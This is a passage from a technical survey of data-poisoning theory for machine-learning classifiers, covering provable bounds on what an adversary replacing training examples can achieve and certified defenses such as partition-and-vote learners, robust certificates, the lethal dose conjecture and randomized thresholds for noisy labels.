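When applied to a training set, the theorem covers any deterministic learner and any property of the trained model that the adversary can test efficiently. In polynomial time, an online attacker can replace at most k of the n examples with correctly labelled ones and raise the probability of that property from μ by at least order μk/√n. (The paper's formal statement omits the factor μ, but the proof gives the bound with it.) Each example can also be an entire batch of records from one provider, in which case n and k count batches.

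For small budgets and a fixed μ, earlier results guaranteed only a gain of order k/n, because the adversary controlled random positions. For μ = 0.5 and control over a random 0.1 per cent of the examples, the multi-party bound guarantees a gain of 0.00035. An adversary who chooses which ten of 10,000 examples to replace is guaranteed about 50 times as much.

Even so, raising a probability from 50 to 51.8 per cent would hardly justify replacing ten examples, and for μ = 0.01 the guaranteed increase is only from 1 to 1.09 per cent. For a larger effect with so few examples, an adversary needs a learner that is easier to influence than the worst case, such as one whose prediction for a patient depends mainly on a few similar records.

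The attack also requires a great deal of computation. Estimates of g must be more accurate here, because errors could hide a small gain. With n = 10,000 and μ = 0.5, the parameters in the proof require an error below 10⁻⁹, and each such estimate takes more than 10¹⁷ training runs. An attacker who only wants to recognise differences of 0.005 needs far fewer, since about 250,000 runs reduce the standard error to 0.001.

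### Computational isoperimetry

The same theorem gives information about the geometry of product spaces that McDiarmid's and Talagrand's bounds lack. An isoperimetric inequality in the narrow sense concerns k = 1 and bounds the size of the boundary of a set T, meaning the points outside T that a single change can bring into it. Etesami and colleagues show that, in a product space with entries of any kind, the k-expansion of T has probability at least μ plus a gain of order μk/√n, provided μ is not close to 1 and k is at most of order √n/μ.

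They call the result computational because it comes with a polynomial-time algorithm. Given a random point and a way to test membership in T, the algorithm changes at most k entries and reaches a point in T with at least that probability.

For fair bits and a fixed k, an offline algorithm could try every possible change. With n = 10,000, there are 10,000 ways to change one bit and about 50 million ways to change two. This fails if an entry can take an enormous number of values, as a patient's record can. It also fails online, because the later entries don't exist yet.

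### Rare outcomes

The bound is weakest when μ is small. For the threshold set of n = 10,000 fair bits with initial probability μ = 0.01, a single replacement raises the probability by 0.00053, while the theorem guarantees 0.000085, about a sixth of that. The ratio of the actual increase to the guaranteed one grows like the square root of ln(1/μ), so for a single replacement the bound is too small by only a modest factor, even for very rare outcomes.

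The gap between the two becomes large with more replacements. At k = 233, an attacker reaches the threshold set with probability 99 per cent. For an arbitrary target set with μ = 0.01, the two-step proof guarantees an offline attacker with unlimited computing power a success probability of at least 73 per cent. The 2021 bound for online polynomial-time attackers gives 3 per cent, and the layered attack gives about 7. MUCIO's bound gives no guarantee until k is about 430, then rises quickly to 99 per cent at k = 607.

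The main cause is the fixed threshold. An attacker who begins at μ = 0.01 uses λ = 0.0001 throughout, and the analysis counts a gain of only 0.0001 for each replacement, even after g has risen to one half. A proof that used MUCIO's proportional gains and counted replacements from k = 1 upwards might do better, but Etesami and colleagues report that they could not build their small-budget attack on MUCIO.

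The jumps of Cleve and Impagliazzo don't fill the gap either. For small μ, their argument gives a jump of order μ/√n with probability of order μ, so one replacement gains only on the order of μ²/√n. Etesami and colleagues pose as an open question whether an adversary can always find jumps whose size times probability is of order μ/√n.

### The exact answer for fair bits

For fair bits, an online attacker can guarantee as much as an offline one. If the target set has initial probability at least B(n, t), an online attacker with budget k can raise it to at least B(n, t − k), and when μ is not too small, a polynomial-time attacker can come arbitrarily close to this bound. The bound is optimal because even an offline attacker can do no better against the threshold set. An online attacker with budget k can reach the target only from points in its k-expansion, so the theorem also gives a new proof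 of Harper's bound for these probabilities.

On a particular target set, seeing all the bits in advance can still help. Suppose three voters each vote 0 or 1, and an adversary who may change one vote wants all three to agree. Offline, the adversary changes the odd vote out and always succeeds. Online, it has to act as soon as the second voter disagrees with the first, and the third voter may then disagree with both, so it succeeds three times in four. By the theorem, when μ is the probability of a threshold set, this advantage disappears in the worst case over all sets of probability μ. For other values of μ, an online attacker needs at most one more change than an offline one to guarantee the same success rate.

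The proof is by induction on n, and five voters under the majority rule illustrate the step. After the first vote, the probability that the majority is 1 is 11/16 if the vote was 1 and 5/16 if it was 0. Consider an adversary who wants the majority to be 1 and may change one vote. If the first vote is 0 and the adversary keeps it, using the change on the other four votes raises the probability from 5/16 to 11/16. If the adversary turns the 0 into a 1, it has no changes left and the probability is again 11/16. If the first vote is 1, the adversary keeps it and later uses its change to raise the probability from 11/16 to 15/16. The average of 11/16 and 15/16 is 13/16, or 26 of the 32 sequences, as Harper's theorem requires.

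Under other rules with initial probability ½, the two possible values of the first vote lead to a different pair of probabilities, μ₀ and μ₁, where μ₁ is the larger. The proof has to show that no such pair leaves the adversary worse off than the majority rule's pair, 5/16 and 11/16.

For this, Etesami and colleagues define a function ℓ for each n and k. It equals B(n, t − k) when μ = B(n, t), and straight lines connect these points. The induction hypothesis is that with n − 1 bits remaining, an attacker can always reach at least ℓ. Two cases cover every division:

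- If μ₀ and μ₁ are closer together than under the threshold rule, the attacker keeps the first bit. The function ℓ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, so bringing two points closer together around the same midpoint can't reduce the average of their values.
- If they are farther apart, the attacker changes the worse value of the first bit to the better one. Its prospects then depend only on μ₁, which is larger than under the threshold rule, and ℓ never decreases.

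Keeping and changing are equally good at the threshold rule's division, and the average of the two resulting values equals B(n, t − k) by Pascal's identity. The same argument works between the threshold probabilities, where the proof needs the full concavity of ℓ. Khorasgani, Maji and Wang had used similar piecewise-linear functions for one corruption without a chosen direction.

An actual attacker doesn't know the best result possible against the learner's rule, but it can compute ℓ. At each bit, it estimates g by simulation for both values of the bit, applies ℓ with the budget it would have left in each case, and changes the bit if changing it gives the higher number. An error of ε in the estimate of the initial probability lowers the attacker's success probability by at most about ε/μ.

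The exact result also holds if the last message is arbitrarily long, as long as the other n − 1 are fair bits. When every entry in the training set is a full record, the best guarantee for small budgets is still of order μk/√n.

### One corruption and large alphabets

In *Optimally-secure Coin-tossing against a Byzantine Adversary* (2021), Khorasgani, Maji and Wang looked for exact constants when messages can have any length but the adversary corrupts only one party, before seeing its message. With fair bits, a threshold rule minimises the adversary's influence towards 0 and towards 1 simultaneously. With larger alphabets, limiting the bias towards one outcome can allow a large bias towards the other. In the AND protocol, for example, one corruption can hardly help an adversary who wants a 1, but any single party can force a 0.

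Khorasgani and colleagues therefore measure a protocol's insecurity by the most that the adversary can raise or lower the probability of a 1. This quantity is hard to handle directly, so they work with a score that adds the possible changes in the two directions. Threshold rules minimise this score among all protocols with the same initial probability, however long the messages are. Since the insecurity is at least half the score, a threshold rule is at most twice as insecure as the best protocol. If no threshold rule has a given initial probability, the first party can choose at random between two neighbouring threshold rules, and the resulting protocol is at most four times as insecure as the best one.

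Such an adversary can shift the outcome of a majority vote among 10,001 fair bits by 0.4 percentage points. It can therefore shift the outcome of every other single-turn protocol with 10,001 parties and an initial probability of one half by at least 0.2 points in one direction or the other.

This also implies that if a set in a product space over any alphabet has probability one half, either its own boundary or that of its complement has probability at least of order 1/√n. Applying Etesami and colleagues' theorem to such a set and then to its complement shows that each boundary has probability at least 0.18 per cent for n = 10,000, almost as much as the 0.2 per cent guaranteed for the larger of the two. Khorasgani and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in believing that, for a single change and a large alphabet, no useful guarantee could cover both boundaries separately. Their belief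 is correct for an adversary who commits before seeing the message, as the AND protocol shows.

### Parties that speak more than once

In all these results, each party sends one message. In federated learning, however, a hospital may send an update in each of a thousand training rounds, and an adversary who corrupts the hospital controls all its later updates. With 100 hospitals there are 100,000 messages, whose square root, about 316, exceeds the number of hospitals, so a useful bound has to count parties instead of messages.

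In 2020 Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved Ben-Or and Linial's conjecture that majority is nearly optimal even when parties may speak any number of times. In any protocol with n parties, an adaptive adversary with unlimited computing power can force one of the two outcomes with probability close to 1 by corrupting √n parties, up to logarithmic factors. In some protocols, such as AND, it can't choose which one. A replacing attacker can force either outcome, provided that outcome is not too unlikely under honest play.

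Earlier attacks search for the message that changes g the most. Haitner and Karidi-Heller's attack instead uses the variance v of the change in g that the next message will cause. When v is not negligible, the attacker corrupts the sender with probability proportional to √v and draws the message from a distorted distribution, in which each message's probability is multiplied by 1 + (change in g)/√v. In a majority vote, g changes by √v for a vote of 1 and by −√v for a vote of 0, so the factors are 2 and 0 and a corrupted party always votes 1. The basic version of the attack applies only if no message can lower g by a large amount. Other protocols need additional steps.

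The attacker intervenes only some of the time and distorts messages only moderately, so attacked runs remain similar to honest ones. The analysis can therefore rely on the behaviour of honest runs, which is much easier to describe when the same parties speak repeatedly.

The guarantee improves very slowly with n. The bound on the failure probability is 1/log log n, which with natural logarithms is 0.45 for n = 10,000 and still 0.30 for n = 10¹². For federated learning with 100 hospitals, the bound is of no practical use. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Haitner and Karidi-Heller list as an open question whether an adaptive attacker can bring the failure probability down to 2^(−polylog(n)), where polylog(n) is a power of log n. Adaptive attackers can do this against majority voting, and a replacing attacker can do it against every protocol in which each party speaks once.

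## Learners that withstand targeted poisoning, 2020 to 2022

An attack that works against every learner can do no more damage than it does to the most resistant one. To find that limit, we have to design the learner first and then let the adversary respond to it. Only the adversary knows the test point, and it can replace training examples with others that carry any label, correct or not. The original data is realizable, meaning that some classifier in the hypothesis class H fits all of its labels.

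### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit an adversary's influence by dividing the training set into K blocks, training a separate classifier on each block, and giving a test point the label that most of the classifiers choose. An adversary who inserts or deletes one example changes only one block, and so at most one vote.

This works only if an example's block does not depend on the rest of the data. If the first 50 examples formed one block and the next 50 another, deleting the first example would shift all the others and could change every block. Levine and Feizi therefore calculate the block number from the example itself, using the sum of the pixel values for images.

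Suppose a learner trains on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, split into 1,200 blocks of about 50. For one test image, 1,000 classifiers vote for "7", 120 vote for "1", and the other 80 vote for other digits. The adversary does most damage by turning votes for "7" into votes for "1", and each such change shortens the lead of 880 by two. After 439 changes, "7" is still ahead by two votes. One more change produces a tie, which the learner resolves in favour of the smaller digit, "1". The learner can therefore certify that no combination of up to 439 insertions and deletions will change its answer. A replacement is a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two blocks, so the certificate covers 219 replacements. In Levine and Feizi's test with 1,200 blocks, about half the test images received both a correct label and a certificate of at least 448.

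The learner calculates the certificate from data that may already be poisoned, but the certificate is still valid. If the honest training set lies within the certified distance of the one the learner received, both lead to the same label, though that label may be wrong.

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of blocks, so large certificates require many blocks, which leaves little data for each classifier. When Levine and Feizi went from 1,200 blocks to 3,000, the accuracy of the individual classifiers fell from 77 to 50 per cent, and the median certificate rose only from 448 to 509.

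If the adversary may replace examples but not reorder them, the blocks can be consecutive runs of examples, and each replacement affects only one block. With two possible labels, no 14 replacements can overturn a vote of 45 to 15. The calculations below use this version.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than n

A certificate is available only after training, and nothing so far ensures that it will be large. Gao and colleagues guaranteed this for budgets k that grow more slowly than n. They use K = √(kn) blocks, so each block contains √(n/k) examples and the adversary can affect at most a fraction √(k/n) of the blocks. As k/n tends to zero, the block size grows without limit and that fraction tends to zero.

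With n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, for example, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, and the adversary can reach 1 per cent of them. Suppose that a classifier trained on 100 examples errs on 2 per cent of patients on average. Then at most 6 per cent of patients can be misclassified by a third or more of the classifiers, since a larger share would push the average above 2 per cent. For all other patients, more than two thirds of the votes are correct, so changing 1 per cent of the votes can't overturn the result.

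If the adversary can also reorder the examples, the learner must assign them to blocks by a formula, as Levine and Feizi do. Identical examples would then all go to the same block, which could make the block sizes very unequal. Gao and colleagues avoid this by including in the formula the number of copies of the example that have already appeared.

They also describe a simpler defence, which trains a single classifier on a random sample of √(n/k) examples and assumes the adversary can't see the learner's random choices. In the example above, the sample is 100 examples out of a million, and the chance that it contains any of the 100 poisoned ones is at most 1 per cent. Unlike a vote, this method always produces a classifier in H if the original learner does, but it provides no certificates.

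### Why the universal attack does not defeat the vote

This result is consistent with the universal attack of 2018, which defeats every deterministic learner, including one that takes a vote. The attack's budget, √(n ln(1/(μγ))), also grows more slowly than n when μ is fixed. For a vote over K blocks, however, μ shrinks exponentially on most test points as K grows, which increases the budget the attack needs.

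Fix a test point, and let p be the probability that a classifier trained on one honest block errs on it, with p below ½. The blocks have no examples in common, so the votes are independent. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the number of wrong votes, bounds the probability that at least half of them are wrong:

μ ≤ e^(−2K(½ − p)²).

By the bound on the mean distance to a target set, an adversary with no cap on its budget needs at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2) replacements on average. Substituting the bound on μ shows that this expression is at least

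(½ − p)√(nK).

The adversary has to change at least (½ − p)K votes on average to overturn the vote, and each change requires at least one replacement. Since K can't exceed n, √(nK) is at least K, so the universal attack is never guaranteed to succeed with fewer replacements than the vote can withstand. The two numbers are equal only if every block contains one example, which makes the learner a plain majority vote over the data.

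The rule "positive if blood pressure exceeds t" shows which patients remain vulnerable. With n = 1,000,000 examples and an adversary who may replace k = 3,400 of them, the learner can use 13,600 blocks of 73 examples, four blocks for each replacement. Each block's classifier calls a patient positive only if his reading is at least as high as the lowest reading among the block's positive examples. When the data is unpoisoned, a classifier never errs on a negative patient, and it errs on a positive one only if none of its 73 examples has a reading between t and his.

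If 5 per cent of the population lies in that gap, p is 2.4 per cent. The adversary would have to change about 6,500 votes, almost twice as many as it can. The universal bound on the average is at least 55,000 replacements. But if the gap contains less than about 1.9 per cent of the population, more than a quarter of the classifiers err even without an attack, and 3,400 replacements can bring the wrong votes up to half. The adversary only has to pick blocks with exactly one example in the gap and swap that example for a correctly labelled one from elsewhere. So about 98 per cent of patients are safe.

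For about half of the other 2 per cent, the gap contains less than 0.95 per cent of the population, so most classifiers err and the vote is usually wrong even without an attack. The other half are vulnerable to attack, although honest training almost never fails on most of them. For a patient with 1.8 per cent of the population in the gap, μ is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The universal theorem gives no guarantee for such a patient at this budget, but an adversary who knows how this learner works succeeds nearly every time.

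### Budgets proportional to n

When the adversary controls a fixed fraction of the data, however small, some classes are much more vulnerable than thresholds. In an example by Gao and colleagues, patients are points on two horizontal circles of equal size, one above the origin and the other the same distance below it. The classifiers in H divide space with a plane through the origin. The true rule uses the horizontal plane, so the upper circle is positive and the lower one negative.

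To attack a patient on the upper circle, the adversary chooses a short arc around him and the arc directly opposite on the lower circle, and flips every label in both. A tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly. The data now look exactly like honest data from the tilted rule. A learner that would discover the tilted rule if it were true must therefore adopt it now, and it gets the patient wrong. It follows that any learner whose error on honest data tends to zero for every rule in H has an adversarial risk close to 1 once n is large enough, for every fixed η above zero. (If the learner may output classifiers outside H, the adversary also has to place the arc at random around the patient, so that he does not always sit in the middle.)

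A learner can avoid this only by accepting some error on honest data. Suppose it votes over blocks of 1/(7η) examples and keeps the blocks that size however much data it has. The two arcs together have probability 2η/3, so 91 per cent of the blocks contain no example from either arc, and the flipped labels barely affect the vote. For the same reason, the learner misses arcs of this size when the data is honest and the tilted rule is the true one.

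### The optimal error rate

Hanneke and colleagues determined how large this added error has to be. Their learner also votes over blocks, with about seven blocks for each replacement in the budget. Its base learner is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. When trained on m honest examples, this algorithm errs with probability at most d/(m + 1), averaged over training sets and test points. With 7k blocks, m is about 1/(7η), so the fraction of wrong votes is at most 7dη on average.

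By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given value is at most its mean divided by that value. The fraction of wrong votes therefore reaches one sixth with probability at most 6 × 7dη = 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth of the votes are wrong before the attack, and the adversary can change about another seventh, which leaves the wrong votes below a third. The adversarial risk is therefore at most 42dη.

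Hanneke and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. With 4k blocks instead of 7k, the vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the classifiers err on honest data. The average fraction of wrong votes on honest data is at most 4dη, so the same argument gives a risk of at most 16dη. For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the learner uses 400 blocks of 2,500 examples and has an adversarial risk of at most 1.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues' choice of 10,000 blocks would leave 100 examples in each, and the same argument would only bound the risk at about 20 per cent.

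No learner can improve on the order dη for every distribution. To see why, suppose H shatters d points. Of these, d − 1 represent rare kinds of patient, with probability η/2 each, and the last point has the remaining probability. A separate fair coin toss decides the true label of each rare kind. Because H shatters the points, whatever labels come up, some classifier in H fits them.

A test patient belongs to a rare kind with probability (d − 1)η/2. The training set contains ηn/2 patients of the same kind on average, so by Markov's inequality it contains at most ηn of them with probability at least one half. In that case the adversary is allowed to label them all 0 or all 1. If the learner's answer depends on this choice, the adversary picks the labels that make it wrong. If the answer is the same either way, it doesn't depend on the true label, so it is wrong half the time. For a deterministic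 learner, this gives an adversarial risk of at least (d − 1)η/8 on average over the coin tosses, so at least one choice of labels gives a risk at least that high.

The paper's bound is the smaller of dη/32 and 1 per cent. It also covers learners with private randomness and almost all classes with d = 1. When n is large, the adversary can deal with rare kinds whose probability is just under η, which raises the bound for deterministic learners to nearly (d − 1)η/2. For large d, this is still only about 1/32 of 16dη. Hanneke and colleagues list the exact constant as an open question.

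The adversary can carry out this attack without false labels by replacing the rare patients with correctly labelled common ones, as in the earlier attack on PAC learning. The best achievable risk is therefore also of order dη when the poisoned examples are all correctly labelled.

An adversary who doesn't know the test point has much less power. Under nasty noise, which is untargeted, a learner has to accept a risk of about 2η, whatever the VC dimension d. A targeted adversary with the same budget can see which of d − 1 rare kinds of patient the test patient belongs to and erase the evidence about that kind, whereas an untargeted adversary has to choose a kind in advance. For d = 100 and η = 0.01 per cent, the untargeted limit is about 0.02 per cent, while the lowest adversarial risk a learner can achieve under targeted poisoning is between 0.5 and 16 per cent.

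### One classifier instead of a vote

A vote among straight-line rules is usually not a straight-line rule itself, which makes it harder to interpret and slower to apply. A learner that always outputs a member of H is called proper. Hanneke and colleagues used a quantity called the projection number to build a proper learner for half-spaces, the classifiers that divide space with a flat boundary. The projection number is the smallest number ℓ such that, for any collection of classifiers in H, some single member of H matches their majority vote wherever fewer than one in ℓ of them differ from it.

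For half-spaces, ℓ equals d, so the proper learner needs near-unanimous votes, with at most about one dissenting vote in 2d, whereas an ordinary vote needs only a majority. To keep the adversary's share of the blocks this small, the learner uses 5dk blocks. Each block is then so small that its classifier's average error can reach 5d²η. Markov's inequality contributes another factor of 4d, giving a final bound of 20d³η. For d = 3 and η = 0.01 per cent, this is 5.4 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the ordinary vote. Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound is only linear in d, so they leave open how much of the difference is unavoidable.

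### Distributions that are not the worst

The order dη applies to the worst-case distribution. Gao and colleagues analysed the case where the honest examples come uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions and a plane through the centre separates the labels. Such planes have VC dimension d. The learner picks the plane that disagrees with the fewest training examples.

The true plane disagrees with at most ηn examples in the poisoned set. The learner can choose another plane only if that plane does at least as well, so it disagrees with at most 2ηn examples in the honest set. With plentiful data, its risk is then at most about 2η. Two planes at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of the sphere, so the chosen plane lies within an angle 2πη of the true plane. The adversary can therefore change the labels only of points within that angle of the true boundary, which have a total probability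 of at most 2√(2πd) · η, or about 5√d · η.

With d = 10,000, an adversary who corrupts 0.002 per cent of the data can therefore harm at most 1 per cent of the test points. The general bound of 16dη exceeds 1 here, so it gives no guarantee.

The factor √d comes from the concentration of measure that Lévy found on the sphere. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies within a distance of order 1/√d of any plane through its centre, so tilting the plane slightly is enough to reach most points. Gao and colleagues also use this for an attack. With η = 20/√d and enough data, an adversary who only flips labels can make any proper learner that succeeds on honest data err on 99 per cent of test points. This takes 20 per cent of the labels for d = 10,000 and 2 per cent for d = 1,000,000.

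### Unlimited additions with correct labels

Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke, Jian Qian and Han Shao (2021) considered an adversary who can add any number of examples, as long as every label is correct. Gao and colleagues report that the four proved some results showing that learning remains possible and others showing that it does not.

Partition and vote offers no protection against such an adversary, who can reach every block, but some learners don't need that protection. Suppose a learner of blood pressure thresholds uses the lowest positive reading in the whole training set as its threshold. It misclassifies only positive patients whose readings are below it. Correctly labelled additions can lower this threshold towards the true one but never raise it, so they can't cause new errors.

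For other classes, no learner is safe. Consider small circles of one fixed size on the surface of a globe. Each classifier in H labels the points of one circle 1 and all other points 0, or does the reverse. This class has a finite VC dimension, so it is PAC learnable. Compare two situations in which the test point is x:

- The honest examples come from a circle C that contains x, and the true rule labels C as 1 and everything else as 0. The adversary finds the circle C′ that touches C from outside at x, and adds n examples from it, correctly labelled 0.
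- The honest examples come from C′, and the true rule labels C′ as 0 and everything else as 1. The adversary adds n examples from C, correctly labelled 1.

In both situations, the learner receives n examples from C labeled 1 and n examples from C′ labeled 0, in random order. But the correct label of x is 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If both situations are equally likely and the circles lie in random positions, every learner is wrong half the time. Without the added examples, the learner could infer the label of every test point from a single clean example.

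### Certifying that a label is correct

The certificate from a vote guarantees only that the attack has not changed the answer. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke and Dravyansh Sharma studied a stronger certificate, which guarantees that the answer is correct despite the attack.

If the true rule belongs to H and the adversary has replaced at most k examples, the true rule disagrees with at most k examples in the data the learner receives. The learner can therefore examine all classifiers in H that disagree with at most k examples. If they all give a patient the same label, that label must be correct.

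For blood pressure thresholds with n = 1,000,000 and k = 3,400, the learner can certify the correct label for all but about 1.4 per cent of patients, whatever the adversary does. If a patient has more than 6,800 honest examples between his reading and the true threshold, any rule that gives him the wrong label disagrees with all of those examples. The adversary can remove at most 3,400 of these disagreements, so more than 3,400 remain and the learner can rule out the wrong label.

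In the example of the two circles, the same method certifies no patient's label. For every patient, some tilted plane gives the opposite label and disagrees with fewer than k honest examples. No learner could safely certify a label as correct there, since the tilted rule might be the true one. Because d is 3, a vote over blocks still labels all but a fraction 48η of the patients correctly, but it cannot prove that any particular patient's label is correct.

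Certificates of correctness also require knowing in advance that H contains the true rule and that the adversary's budget is at most k. A vote certificate needs neither assumption and holds for any distribution and any base learner.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The order dη describes a whole class of classifiers under its worst distribution. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a rule for each task and test point. Let m be the number of honest examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the point correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture states that an adversary can reduce any learner trained on n examples to guessing by inserting and deleting, on average, on the order of n/m examples. Intuitively, if one example in m is poisoned, any m examples will probably include a poisoned one.

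The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore the data and happen to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues exclude them by specifying which learners count as plausible for each task, for example those that swap two labels in their predictions whenever the two are swapped throughout the training set.

They prove that the adversary can succeed in two simple tasks. In one, each of r equally common groups has its own label, and the learner must learn which label belongs to which group. In the other, r equally common inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise. For both tasks, m is of order r because a relevant example appears only about once in every r examples, and the adversary succeeds by corrupting a fraction of order 1/r of the training examples.

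The conjecture agrees with the rate dη in the realizable case, where a learner needs about d/ε honest examples to reach error ε. With m = d/ε, the tolerable corrupted fraction η is of order 1/m = ε/d, so the error ε is of order dη. The conjecture also fits the rare kinds of patient in the lower bound. A kind with probability η/2 appears about once in 2/η examples, so m is of order 1/η, and the corrupted fraction that makes the learner fail is of order η.

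If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is optimal up to a constant factor. A learner that needs m examples can vote over n/m blocks, and the vote withstands on the order of n/m changes. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the extension in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which lets each example contribute to several classifiers. In practice, this favors base learners that need less data, because smaller blocks allow more votes. By training on randomly altered copies of the images, Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the certified budgets on one image collection and tripled them on another.

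A year later, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still described the statement as a conjecture proved for particular cases. It also pointed out that the conjecture overestimates untargeted attacks, because the poisoned examples that cause one test point to be misclassified may have no effect on another. This is also the reason for the gap between dη and η.

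As Wang and colleagues state it, the conjecture also covers noisy labels, where it can't hold with a fixed constant. Suppose each record is "yes" with probability 0.52 and the right answer is "yes". A majority vote needs about m = 1,000 honest records to be right 90 per cent of the time. For n = 1,000,000 records, the conjectured lethal dose is n/m, or about 1,000 changes, times a constant. But "yes" leads by about 40,000 records, so an adversary needs about 20,000 insertions or deletions on average to make the majority wrong half the time, which is 20 times n/m. With a probability of 0.502, m is about 100,000, and for large n the adversary needs about 200 times n/m changes. The ratio keeps growing as the probability approaches 0.5.

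The paper's third case, in which each class follows a normal distribution, has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues prove only a lower bound on m for this case, and that bound is too low when the two nearest classes are almost equally close to the test point. For tasks like these, a single majority over all the data can withstand far more poisoning than a vote over separate blocks.

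## Noisy labels and the learner's randomness, 2022 to 2025

In the realizable case, the vote over blocks is safe on most test points because nearly all the block classifiers agree. When the labels are noisy, the vote on some test points stays close to even no matter how large the training set is, and a small number of changes to the training data can flip the result.

The difference appears even when every record describes the same x. Suppose the label is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not, and H contains only the two constant answers. In the realizable case, all honest labels are the same, so a majority vote is right unless the adversary changes at least half of them. If about half of these patients recover, the adversary can change the majority as easily as it could for the yes/no records.

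### The coin problem

Hanneke and colleagues turned this case into a game. The adversary chooses a coin that lands 1 with probability p. The coin produces n training tosses and one test toss. The adversary sees all n + 1 tosses and changes up to ηn of the training tosses. The learner receives the altered training tosses and predicts the test toss.

Without an adversary, the learner can estimate p and predict the more likely side, so its error approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p. The excess error is the learner's error minus this optimal error.

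### Every deterministic rule has a breaking point

Suppose a deterministic rule outputs 1 with probability α(p) after n honest tosses of a coin with bias p. If the rule outputs 1 on the sequence of all zeros, the adversary picks p = 0 and the rule is always wrong without any tampering. The same happens with p = 1 if the rule outputs 0 on the sequence of all ones. For every other rule, α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Since α is a polynomial in p, and therefore continuous, it equals ½ at some bias q.

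At bias q, the sequences that lead the rule to output 0 and those that lead it to output 1 form two target sets, each with initial probability ½. By Talagrand's inequality, for each set, all but a fraction 1/n of honest sequences lie within √(n ln(2n)) changes of it. The adversary moves the sequence into the set whose output contradicts the test toss, which raises the rule's error to at least 1 − 1/n. For a million tosses, this takes at most about 3,800 changes, or 0.38 per cent of the data.

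For the majority rule, q is ½, so the error rises from one half to almost 1. The adversary can do similar damage with a coin that is easier to predict, but it must make more changes. If q is at most ½, it picks a coin with bias p = q − η′ and turns each 0 in the training data into a 1 with probability η′/(1 − p). The altered tosses then have exactly the same distribution as unaltered tosses of a coin with bias q. This step takes η′n changes on average and, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, no more than η′n + √(n ln n/2).

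With η′ = 0.10 and a million tosses, the coin lands 1 40 per cent of the time, so a learner who knew this would err on 40 per cent of test tosses. Shifting the bias takes at most about 102,600 changes, and the final step takes another 3,800. By altering 10.6 per cent of the data, the adversary raises the majority rule's error to more than 99.999 per cent. In general, the optimal error is at most ½ − η′ and the error under attack is close to 1, so the error under attack is at least twice the optimal error.

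Most of this damage depends on the adversary knowing the test toss, which no learner could predict. An adversary who knew only p could at best push the majority towards the less likely side. This is possible only if p is within about η of ½, and the error then rises by at most about 2η. With η = 1 per cent, the increase is at most about 2 percentage points instead of 50. Whether an attacker can know the toss depends on where the noise comes from. A loan applicant may know he will default even though his application looks just like those of people who repay. But if a patient's recovery depends on chance, nobody can know the outcome in advance.

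The impossibility result applies to learners required to come within a small amount of the optimal error. Hanneke and colleagues also found a deterministic learner whose adversarial risk is at most a constant times the optimal error, plus a term of order dη. It votes over blocks as before, but its base learner is a version of the one-inclusion graph algorithm that tolerates noise. Counting each noisy label as another corrupted example would also give a bound, but with the noise multiplied by d. The constant in their proof is at least 6, so the bound is no better than guessing once the best classifier errs on 8.3 per cent of patients. The coin problem shows that no deterministic learner can bring the constant below 2, and Hanneke and colleagues left its best value open.

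### A random threshold

A majority vote fails because the adversary knows exactly where the prediction changes. Suppose instead that the learner draws a threshold θ at random from an interval of width w centred on ½, and predicts 1 if the fraction of ones in its data is at least θ.

Let the true bias be ½ + u, and let n be large enough for the honest fraction of ones to be close to it. If the test toss is 1, the adversary lowers the fraction by η, and the learner predicts 1 with probability ½ + (u − η)/w. If the test toss is 0, the adversary raises the fraction by η, and this probability becomes ½ + (u + η)/w. (Near the ends of the interval, these expressions overstate the adversary's power.) Weighting the two cases by the chances of a 1 and a 0 gives an error of

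½ + (η − 2u²)/w.

The optimal error is ½ − |u|, so the excess is |u| + (η − 2u²)/w. It is largest at |u| = w/4, where it equals

w/8 + η/w.

The first term is present even without an adversary, because θ sometimes makes the learner predict the less likely label when the coin is only slightly biased. The second term comes from poisoning, and it shrinks as w grows because the adversary can change the prediction only when θ lies within η of the honest fraction. Choosing w = √η makes the excess of order √η. The best choice is w = √(8η), which gives an excess of √(η/2). The table shows the excess in percentage points for η = 0.01.

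| Width w of the interval | Cost without an adversary | Cost of poisoning | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed threshold) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.28 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.50 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 1.00 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 13.5 |

In the last row, the learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the fraction of ones among the training tosses, which is the same as copying one of those tosses chosen at random.

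Chornomaz and colleagues describe another way to get an excess of order √η, which is to take a majority vote over a random sample of about 1/η tosses. For η = 0.01, a sample of 101 tosses has a largest excess of about 9 percentage points. On average, about one toss in the sample is altered, and it seldom decides the result because the typical margin in 101 fair tosses is about eight votes.

### Nine coins that no learner can handle

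No rule, randomized or not, can do better than order √η on every coin. To see this for η = 0.01, let G(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 when its data looks like honest tosses of a coin with bias p. Consider the seven biases 0.44, 0.46, and so on up to 0.56. At each of them, the adversary makes the data look like bias p − 0.01 if the test toss is 1 and like p + 0.01 if it is 0. The learner's error is then

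p · (1 − G(p − 0.01)) + (1 − p) · G(p + 0.01),

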